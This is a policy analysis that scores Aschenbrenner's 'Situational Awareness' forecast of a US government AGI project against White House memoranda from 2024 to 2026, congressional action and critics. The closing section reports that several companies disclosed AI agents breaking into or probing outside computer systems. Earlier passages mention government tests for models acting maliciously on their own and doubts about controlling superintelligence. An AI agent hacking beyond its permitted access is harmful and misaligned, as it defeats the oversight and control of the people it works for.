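# Aschenbrenner's forecast that Washington would treat AGI as a top national security priority

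## What Aschenbrenner predicted and how to score it

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the future of artificial intelligence. He argued that AI could do the work of AI researchers by 2027, that it would then speed up its own development, and that machines far smarter than people would exist by 2030. He also predicted that the US national security establishment would be slow to notice at first but would then take charge of building these machines. The essay spread quickly, and within three weeks Axios had summarized it in ten takeaways (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits it with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence from Silicon Valley into the mainstream. A commission that advises Congress has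 since recommended such a project for AGI.

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their human supervisors. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) repeats his account that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 after he shared a security memo with its board. He now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, that bets on the essay's view of the future. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence' in 2028*). The letter also reported a 65 percent loss in the third quarter, though the fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September.

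Aschenbrenner's fund gives him a financial interest in being believed. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, raised this concern two months after the essay came out, and also warned of the danger of persuading security officials that the stakes are existential. Dubach adds that the policies Aschenbrenner favours would help many of his trades. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a good reason to hold him to what he wrote in 2024.

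Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than humans. He calls a government-led effort to build AGI and, soon afterwards, superintelligence "The Project".

The political forecast depends on a technical one. If the technical forecast had failed, Washington would have had nothing to respond to, and there would be little point in scoring the political one. Aschenbrenner extrapolated two trends, the growth of computing power and the growing efficiency of algorithms, and expected their combined effect to rise about 100,000-fold over GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by the end of 2027. That would repeat the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. Kannegieter objected that language models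 could not reason and that surveyed AI researchers did not expect even odds of automating AI research until around 2060. The first objection now looks weak, because the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from about 60 percent when Aschenbrenner wrote to 94.3 percent in May 2026, by Dubach's count.

### The dates

The political forecast is in the essay's fourth chapter, *IV. The Project*, which attaches different dates to different events.

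| Date in the essay | Event | Latest date that fits |
|---|---|---|
| "By 2025/2026 or so" | "Truly shocking step-changes" in what AI can do | End of 2026 |
| "Around 26/27 or so" | A somber mood in Washington; officials ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project | End of 2027 |
| "By late 26/27/28" | The Project is under way | End of 2028 |

The chapter's opening summary gives the last deadline as "by 27/28", which drops late 2026 from the window but leaves its end unchanged. The "or so" on the first two dates makes them slightly more approximate.

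Aschenbrenner placed the shock in AI capabilities in 2025/26 and the change of mood in Washington about a year later, because he expects officials to react to what the technology has already done. A common summary of the essay merges these two events, which are the first two rows of the table, and has Washington waking up in 2025–2026. That puts the forecast's deadline at the end of 2026, a year too early.

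### The predicted mechanism

The chapter predicts a chain of events. First, AI brings large technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue and beats PhDs at raw problem-solving, while companies worth $10 trillion make the boom hard to ignore. If that is not enough, AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work in 2027/28. Leading scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is close.

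Aschenbrenner expects something to frighten officials into action. He suggests it could be an AI system that helps novices make bioweapons, or one that hacks critical infrastructure on its own. It could also be the discovery that Chinese agents have infiltrated the leading AI labs, which he thinks is fairly likely to play a major part in the final trigger. In his forecast, the government then moves "slowly at first, then all at once", as people in the Pentagon and the back rooms of Congress discuss whether to start a Manhattan Project for AGI.

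The part of this chain about China has drawn the most criticism. Aschenbrenner assumed that American labs held secrets worth stealing and that protecting them would preserve a lead. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the best freely downloadable Chinese models three to six months behind the leading American ones. The post argues that if a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy does little more than delay the rival, which weakens the case for The Project. One commenter replied that the gap was still wide enough to keep an arms race urgent. The reply has some force as a defense of the forecast, since officials who believe in a race will act on that belief whether or not the lead lasts.

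Dubach raises a more general doubt about the last step, from alarm to action. Aschenbrenner's method is to commit to one vivid story with specific dates. Dubach argues that this suits processes that follow steady curves, such as spending on data centers, but suits politics poorly, because elections, turnover in office and coalition-building don't follow such curves. The chapter offers little besides history to counter this argument.

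### The two precedents

Aschenbrenner's first precedent is Covid. He recalls that in late February 2020 the virus was already spreading exponentially and almost nobody took it seriously. Within a few weeks the whole country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of GDP. He calls the response "late, crude, blunt", but dramatic.

The second precedent is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb might be possible, and other scientists mocked his appeals for secrecy. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. The government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which did very little. Enrico Fermi, who was running the key experiments, received $6,000 (about $135,000 in today's money) and waited months for it. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but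 the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Szilard believed that the government's slowness had delayed the work by at least a year.

This history is a reason not to score the forecast too early. Anyone scoring Szilard's warnings in the spring of 1940 would have found one weak committee and a few thousand dollars, and would have marked them a failure less than two years before the United States committed itself to building the bomb. Aschenbrenner expects a similarly slow start with AGI, writing that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted".

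But expecting the government to start slowly and act clumsily also makes the forecast hard to refute before its deadline, because inaction and half-measures both fit it. The choice of cases also favours the forecast. The government eventually mobilized in both, and the chapter gives no example of an early alarm that led nowhere. Both mobilizations also came when the danger was plain to everyone, during an epidemic in one case and as the country entered a world war in the other. The forecast has to assume that AI will produce a shock of that kind.

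Dubach also objects to the nuclear comparison, arguing that states could control the bomb because they could control uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it without limit. This is a strong reason to doubt that The Project would keep its secrets, but a weaker reason to doubt that Washington would try.

### What The Project would look like

Several parts of Aschenbrenner's forecast can be checked. He predicts that the leading labs will merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and that a coalition of democracies will form. He also expects the core research team of a few hundred people to move to a secure location, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster to be built in record time. The appropriations would be hard to hide, even if the government managed to conceal the research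 team.

The chapter is much less specific about legal form. Aschenbrenner allows for nationalization but expects a smoother arrangement, similar to the Department of Defense's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He imagines a joint venture among cloud providers, AI labs and the government that would be "functionally a project of the national security state". In a footnote he says this arrangement would be unprecedentedly private for anything comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, since private companies may build parts of a nuclear weapon but may never own a finished one. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest for the same forum, describes the US government nationalizing AGI research, and many readers came away with the same impression.

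Aschenbrenner says twice that his main claim, that The Project will happen whether or not anyone likes it, is descriptive. Yet most of the chapter argues that it should happen. He writes that private labs cannot keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should hold sole command of a technology on which military power depends. He also doubts that startups would slow down for safety during a race, and thinks that only a government could negotiate and enforce limits on other countries. A reader can reject all these arguments and still score the forecast. But the forecast is not entirely independent of them, because he expects Washington to act once officials understand the stakes and see the need as he does.

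His confidence also varies. He calls the Project "inevitable" and doubts only its timing, but in the essay's closing chapter he presents the whole account as the single most likely scenario and admits that he has almost certainly got important parts wrong. Kannegieter complained that such caveats are less prominent than the far more definite headline claims. Scoring has to take the dates into account, so a government project that began in 2033 would support the general idea, but the forecast would still be a miss.

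### Earlier gradings

Others have already graded the essay, and their verdicts on the government's part look inconsistent until one asks which sentence each of them scored.

Jamie Harris had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, check the main claims of Aschenbrenner's essay against the evidence as of March 2026, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) reports that the government's response was behind what Aschenbrenner predicted. The only dated claim in that finding is the AGI project by 27/28, and Harris notes that its deadline had not passed. "Behind" must then refer to the general pace of events, but Aschenbrenner sets no milestone for the government before "26/27 or so", a window that had barely opened in March 2026.

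The two-year scorecard of June 2026, whose author used AI for much of the research and drafting, grades a different sentence, "US government launches a formal AGI project by 27/28". It finds growing involvement by national security bodies but no Project, and leaves the verdict open because the deadline had not passed. That assessment is fair, but Aschenbrenner's chapter predicts only "some form of government AGI project", without the word "formal", so a joint venture built on defense contracts might satisfy his wording and fail the scorecard's. The scorecard lists in advance the evidence that would change several of its other verdicts, but gives no such test for The Project.

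Dubach, using evidence up to 21 May 2026, found that labs had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not provided trillions, and democracies had not formed a coalition. Aschenbrenner expects these developments when AGI is plainly near, "in just a few years", so no deadline had passed, and Dubach calls the political verdict provisional. The verdict also depends on what counts as nationalisation. Dubach writes that Aschenbrenner predicted "full nationalisation" and finds that it had not happened, but grants that "a different version" had partly arrived through expanding defense contracts with AI companies. Aschenbrenner's chapter names defense contracting as a likely route, but the contracts it describes would put the government in charge, which an ordinary purchase of AI services does not do.

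The essay's reputation for accuracy comes from Aschenbrenner's other predictions. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a list of successful ones that Stephen Witt drew up for the *New Yorker* in November 2026. The list covers spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese spying on AI companies, the troubles of traditional software firms and AI that outperforms PhDs, but not a government project. These successes lend some support to the early steps in Aschenbrenner's argument, but they don't test the last step, the government project.

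### Three readings and four checks

Much of the disagreement is about what would count as the forecast coming true. On a weak reading, national security bodies have to treat AI in general as a major issue. On a middle reading, they have to plan specifically for AGI or superintelligence. On a strong reading, they have to treat AGI as the country's top security priority and give it matching funding and authority.

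On the weak reading, Aschenbrenner forecast only that officials would take AI seriously. He deserves very little credit for that, because it was already close to true when he wrote in June 2024. He described Washington's engagement with AI as impressive for so early a stage and praised the controls on exporting advanced chips to China. The middle reading matches his picture of officials debating an AGI Manhattan Project. The strong reading is closest to his own words, because he writes that Washington will come to see AGI as the most important national security challenge since the invention of the atomic bomb.

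Official statements alone cannot settle which reading the evidence supports, because governments often declare a priority without funding it or putting anyone in charge. The table lists four checks that help and roughly what each would show.

| Check | Weak reading | Middle reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of documents | AI is a major security matter | Tasks or plans that concern AGI or superintelligence | AGI ranks above other security matters |
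| Who is in charge | Existing agencies, alongside other duties | An office or official with AGI as an explicit task | A leader with command of a national effort |
| Money | Ordinary budgets for AI | Public funds set aside for AGI | Public funds on the scale of the Manhattan Project or more |
| Power over AI companies | Purchases and voluntary promises | Duties that apply to the most advanced models | Authority to direct, secure or combine the labs |

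The score for wording depends on what a term covers. A document that uses "superintelligence" to refer to chatbots and drones belongs in the first column. The scale for leadership runs from the uranium committee of 1939, which had a subject but no one in command, to the wartime atomic project, which General Leslie Groves led.

Aschenbrenner's spending forecast can be compared with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in The New Atlantis, repeats his figure that each cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, or about $100 billion a year today. The trillions he expects from Congress would far exceed that. The article also notes that Stargate, a data-center venture led by OpenAI and its partners, has commitments of roughly $100 billion a year, and calls it a step towards the project Aschenbrenner wants. The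 source of the money also matters for scoring the forecast, and Stargate's comes from companies and investment funds rather than Congress. Investment on that scale from outside Congress may even make an appropriation less likely, since the clusters are being built without one.

Government power over the companies is the hardest of the four to judge, because Aschenbrenner expects the companies to appear to consent to it. He puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks, which recalls the promises that AI labs made to the White House in 2023. A signed agreement of this kind therefore proves little either way, and what happens to a company that refuses to sign is more useful evidence.

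## The 2024 memorandum, the 2025 AI Action Plan and the 2026 memorandum

Between October 2024 and June 2026, the White House issued three major documents on AI and national security: a memorandum from President Biden, a plan from President Trump's advisers, and a memorandum from Trump that replaced Biden's. Their public texts never mention "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", and they don't discuss AI taking over AI research, although one line in Biden's memorandum comes close. Biden's memorandum has a classified annex, and Trump's memorandum ordered one to be written within 90 days, so officials may have planned for AGI in secret.

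Officials could prepare for AGI without using the term, for instance by guarding the labs or reserving computing power for an emergency. The orders in the documents, and who must carry them out, are therefore better evidence than the wording.

### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essay came out. The official text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes AI as "an era-defining technology" and sets three aims for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security while protecting rights and safety, and to build international rules for AI with its allies.

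*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the 2024 memorandum to an executive order of October 2023 that required officials to write it. That order came seven months before Aschenbrenner published his essay, so the essay did not prompt the memorandum, and the memorandum can't count as the start of the awakening he forecast. He may still have influenced some of the wording, since the published text doesn't show who drafted which clause or when.

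Many of the 2024 memorandum's firmest deadlines concern the testing of frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Biden made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, provided the companies cooperated. The testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

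The 2024 memorandum's phrase about automating the development of other models is the closest any of the three documents comes to Aschenbrenner's subject. His forecast depends on AI that can do AI research in general. Biden's officials asked the narrower question of whether a model could produce other dangerous models, and they planned little response if it could. If testers found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the AI Safety Institute would send the finding and its advice to the developer. It would also summarize its work in a yearly report to the president.

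The memorandum assigned the more sensitive tests to security agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had the same deadline to seek to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. It then had to complete a first evaluation of each frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. This gave weapons experts a reason to study commercial AI closely, which is an early step in Aschenbrenner's forecast. But companies took part voluntarily, and the memorandum gave no agency the power to stop a release.

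The White House also shared Aschenbrenner's concern about spies, writing that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances. Within 90 days, National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to recommend changes to the country's intelligence priorities to help agencies spot such threats sooner. Within 180 days, intelligence officials and other agencies had to list the weak points in the AI supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or to "critical technical artifacts", a term that includes weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government would help companies protect themselves "as necessary", but it set no security standard that labs had to meet.

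NSM-25 provided no money. It told agencies to use existing powers to invest in AI and made everything subject to the funds Congress appropriated. It also came too late for Biden to carry out, because the 90-day deadlines fell on 22 January 2025, two days after he left office, and the model tests were not due until April. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day back in office but did not formally replace NSM-25 until June 2026.

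### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Trump's advisers published their own policy, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. The document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), has three pillars, which are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Hujber, writing for the nonprofit SSTI, reports that they contain more than 90 federal policy actions. The plan describes these actions as "recommended" and names an agency to lead many of them, but it gives no dollar amounts and almost no dates. It is a weaker instruction to the bureaucracy than NSM-25.

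The 2025 AI Action Plan is much more combative in title and tone than the 2024 memorandum. Ford (2025) notes in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats dominance in AI as foundational to American security. In the accompanying press release (White House, 2025), Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser, called winning the AI race "non-negotiable". The plan compares this race to the space race. The comparison is awkward because the government paid for the Apollo program, while the plan leaves AI to "private-sector-led innovation" and promises mainly faster permits, more electricity and fewer rules.

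Trump's advisers kept much of Biden's approach to testing. They chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to lead evaluations of frontier models in partnership with their developers. They warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also wanted to examine American models first because the dangers in these were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have.

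The plan calls for data centers that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" to run AI for the military and intelligence agencies, because these centers would handle some of the government's most sensitive data. Aschenbrenner wanted that kind of protection for the places where companies develop frontier models. The plan mentions the "vastly expanded capabilities" that AI could have in the future only as a further reason to expect that agencies will trust AI with secrets.

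The Action Plan's only recommendation on security at AI companies is that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to guard against hackers, insiders and other threats. The plan does not specify how secure a lab should be or what happens if a lab declines the help.

One proposal looks more like preparation for a mobilization. It calls for the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies that give it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Such agreements would be very useful to a government that wanted to take charge of AGI quickly, but their stated purpose is to let the Pentagon make full use of AI during a major conflict.

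The plan treats AI far more as an industry the United States should dominate than as a weapon it should secure. It proposes tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and closer checks on where advanced chips end up. But it also encourages companies to release models that anyone can download and modify, and says such models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It urges the government to help sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. Promoting open models and exports in this way makes sense only if the main danger is that other countries will adopt Chinese AI instead.

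The plan also promises that AI will help Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it", which officials would have had trouble promising if they had expected AGI of the kind Aschenbrenner describes within two years.

### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Unlike the Action Plan, it consists of orders, most of which were due within 90 or 120 days, by 3 September or 3 October. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) names four pillars. "Adoption" requires agencies to bring AI into use faster. "Adaptation" means fitting commercial or open-source models to government needs, and "assurance" means making sure systems are reliable and controllable. "Accountability" means commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use.

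The adoption pillar requires agencies to give security staff wide access to the best frontier models "without delay". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in new models from several vendors. The stated goal was to close the gap between what the public can use and what security staff can use, which implies that the White House believed its intelligence officers had worse AI than ordinary customers did. Under The Project, the government would instead hold models that the public had never seen.

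The strictest provisions concern control of military AI. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The rule extends to subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

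Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, connect these clauses to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In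 late November Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought the full court would probably grant one.

The dispute supports Aschenbrenner's argument against leaving such technology under a chief executive's sole command, because Hegseth took much the same position. The appeals court's majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

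Hegseth's remedy fits the forecast less well. The government stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to stop military contractors from doing business with it. Neither measure gave officials control over Anthropic's research. If they had believed a leading lab was close to building the most important weapon since the atomic bomb, pushing it away would have been a strange response. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, makes a milder version of this point when he asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

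### How close this comes to Boeing

Parts of NSPM-11 resemble the Boeing-style relationship with the Pentagon that Aschenbrenner expected. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships to help AI companies protect their most advanced technology. The help could include vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats, improving data center security, and technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". The threats listed include distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements.

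These partnerships are open only to "willing" companies, though. A lab that declines them has broken no rule.

The larger difference is who decides what to build. When the Pentagon orders a fighter aircraft, it sets the requirements, pays for much of the development and controls who else may buy the aircraft. AI companies design their models for a commercial market, largely with private money, and the government then adapts what they sell. NSPM-11 lets agencies develop AI themselves as an exception, when commercial products don't suit their needs. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a major buyer of technology that it neither designed nor can copy, and that it would struggle to give up. He thinks the government is using contracts to gain influence over companies it can't outbuild.

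NSPM-11 also encourages the leading labs to compete for government business, whereas under The Project they would merge. Trump's memorandum criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to buy from a diverse range of suppliers, so that no single company can become a choke point. The government could change this policy in a crisis.

The memorandum sets aside no money for any of this. It orders a plan for giving security agencies enough computing power, including high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", and calls for a range where agencies can test AI. Both depend on what Congress appropriates. It also calls for a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on when needed. The reserve might one day help staff a national project, but the order is only to "initiate efforts" to establish it.

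### Reactions to the 2026 memorandum

Commentators disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from careful governance to fast adoption. Rhetoric aside, Horowitz finds more continuity than change, since both presidents wanted agencies to use AI widely and people to remain responsible for it. But he doubts that anyone will trust this White House to follow its own rules. Nguyen identifies one clear change, which is in testing. Biden gave frontier-model testing to a civilian body and made it voluntary, whereas Trump's memorandum has the security agencies test what they buy and makes the results a matter of contract.

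The privacy group EPIC thinks the change is real and harmful. Biden's officials had published a framework alongside NSM-25 that banned some uses of AI, identified others as high-impact and set minimum precautions for these. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains nothing comparable. It also points out that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the law protects many noncitizens too. The first objection is accurate about the memorandum, but Trump also ordered a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems within 90 days, which could restore some of the missing detail. The second objection is harder to answer because the narrower wording is in the text Trump signed.

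Nguyen, Horowitz and EPIC argue about surveillance, weapons, contracts and trust. The most interesting point for Aschenbrenner's forecast is that none of them judges the memorandum by whether it prepares for AGI.

### Military AI and preparation for AGI

Using AI in the armed forces is different from preparing for AGI. Language models for analysts and drones that recognize targets are applications of existing technology. Preparing for AGI would mean deciding in advance who will control it and what to do if an American or Chinese lab is about to build it.

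Most of NSPM-11 concerns the use of existing AI. For example, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a field that still cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is moving quickly to set it up. These are large changes in how the United States plans to fight, but generals could make all of them without believing that AGI is possible.

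An AGI project would need protection against theft, secure data centers, emergency access to computing power, and intelligence on foreign AI projects. Each of these is called for in at least one of the three documents. These provisions are better evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast than drones are, because they would help a national effort start faster if a president ordered one. But they also make sense for a government that expects AI to remain a very useful commercial product.

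The table applies the four checks to the public texts.

| Check | NSM-25 (2024) | AI Action Plan (2025) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | AI is "era-defining"; one test for models that build dangerous models | AI is a race for economic and military dominance | AI is "among the most transformative technologies" for security |
| Who is in charge | Existing agencies, with a coordination group of their chief AI officers | Existing agencies, each with its own recommendations | Existing agencies, with oversight by White House advisers |
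| Money | None set aside | None set aside | None set aside |
| Power over AI companies | Voluntary testing | Mostly voluntary cooperation | Contract terms, with termination as the penalty |

All three documents easily satisfy the weak reading. NSM-25 comes nearest to the middle reading because of its test for models that can develop other models, but that test is a single item on a list of hazards, well short of a plan for AGI. The Action Plan and NSPM-11 fall further short, since neither gives any agency a task specific to AGI or superintelligence.

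The public documents therefore moved slightly away from AGI as AI improved, even while the government became tougher with the companies. The title of Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the second trend. The two trends are compatible because a government that relies more and more on AI products will demand more control over them, whatever it believes about the future of AI.

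None of the three meets the strong reading, but they don't count equally against the forecast. NSM-25 and the Action Plan came out in 2024 and 2025, when Aschenbrenner expected Washington to still be half asleep. Only NSPM-11 falls within his window of "26/27 or so" for the change of mood, and early in it. By then the White House ranked AI "among" the most transformative technologies in the history of American national security and had assigned existing agencies to buy more of it.

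## What Congress did about AGI, 2024 to 2026

The clearest step Congress has taken on AGI is a section of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section orders the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for AGI. The act gives the committee no budget of its own and dissolves it at the end of 2027.

Most of the other evidence that Congress is starting to take AGI seriously consists of advice, hearings and bills. These show which ideas are circulating, but a commission can recommend a program that nobody funds, and a senator can introduce a bill that no colleague supports. A law is stronger evidence because it needs majorities in both chambers, though a clause in the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes, needs less support than a separate law would.

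### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a national AGI project to Congress. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved, listed the AGI project first among ten key recommendations.

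The commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that at least matches people in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. That is a higher bar than Aschenbrenner's AGI and closer to what he calls superintelligence. Under the proposal, Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority for filling orders. The recommendation did not specify a budget or a leader for the program.

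The commission's reasoning was about China. It argued that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. Yet it found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and it described China's record in AI as mixed. In its findings on AI, the commission didn't mention AGI or explain why a government program would reach it sooner than the companies already in the lead.

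Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave more detail in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. He expected the project to run on contracts with AI companies, which Aschenbrenner also thinks likely. When the interviewer raised the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, which leaves open whether either government could control it.

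Congress was then busy with a budget bill, as Axios noted. Two years after the recommendation, it had not created the program.

### The case for a national project and the case against

*America's Superintelligence Project* makes a much fuller argument, drawing on the firm Gladstone AI's interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. It starts from the claim that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. US agencies can't freely spy on American companies, so Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders expected a light penalty at most for poor security, and were far more afraid of falling behind in the race. If he is right, the labs won't fix their security unless someone forces them to.

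Gladstone's second argument is that secure data centers and trustworthy chips take years to build, so a government that waits for proof that superintelligence is near will have nowhere safe to develop it. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and some passages are blacked out in the published version, so the claims about the labs are hard to check.

The same work also gives reasons a project might fail. American data centers depend on Chinese components, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, so a project that used today's supply chain could end up running on hardware China has sabotaged. A large share of the researchers it would need are Chinese nationals. The project would also concentrate power in ways existing checks and balances weren't designed to handle, and nobody knows whether superintelligence can be controlled at all. Gladstone treats these as problems to solve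 before or during a project, though a skeptic could reasonably see the last one as a reason not to start.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to comparing AI to nuclear weapons. She grants that the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a powerful model. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A launch does its damage directly, whereas a released model does harm later, through the many people who misuse it. Gibbons concludes that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and that a program "dedicated to racing" would give it less of both.

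The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the United States could use a lead over China to gain time for safety work. Supporters of a project think a secure lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment. This is plausible only if China is far enough behind and if officials who had justified the project as a race were willing to stop racing.

### Whether the essay helps to cause what it predicts

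A month after Aschenbrenner's essay came out, Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin (2024), published *Against Aschenbrenner*. He argued that the essay is "performative" because describing superintelligence as a contest between nations makes such a contest more likely.

His argument uses securitization theory, in which a danger becomes a security matter only when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. Governments can then take steps that ordinary politics would rule out. He imagines a coal plant whose smoke kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighboring country to bomb the plant, but a missile that killed five people might well bring an airstrike.

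Deogin also cites Nathan Sears, a scholar who studied ten dangers to humanity, from atomic weapons to the loss of biodiversity. Sears found that the great powers failed to act together when they put national survival ahead of the shared danger, as with the atomic bomb, but did better on the ozone hole. By Deogin's count, "national security" appears 31 times in the essay and "humanity" six times. Deogin expects that once leaders believe national survival depends on AGI, they will race even if they have no real competitor.

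Aschenbrenner defends his claim as descriptive, but a description can also affect events, as when a newspaper correctly reports that a bank is in trouble and its readers rush to withdraw their money. If the essay did help bring about a government project, the forecast would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that Aschenbrenner understood how Washington behaves on its own.

There is little sign so far that the essay influenced Congress. The commission's proposal came five months after the essay and shares its main ideas. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner with popularizing those ideas, but also says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years. Kuiken didn't mention the essay when he explained his proposal to Axios. The commission might well have reached the same idea without it, since the Manhattan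 Project is the obvious American precedent for a crash program.

### Hearings and safety bills

Members of Congress have discussed AGI in public. At a House China committee hearing in June 2025, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Later bills also address safety, and few resemble the commission's proposal.

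September 2026 was a good test of how legislators react to an AI scare. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about "self-improving superintelligence", and that several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside computer systems. An AI system that hacks on its own is one of the triggers Aschenbrenner suggested. Several senators responded, but they wanted to restrain AI companies rather than enlist them.

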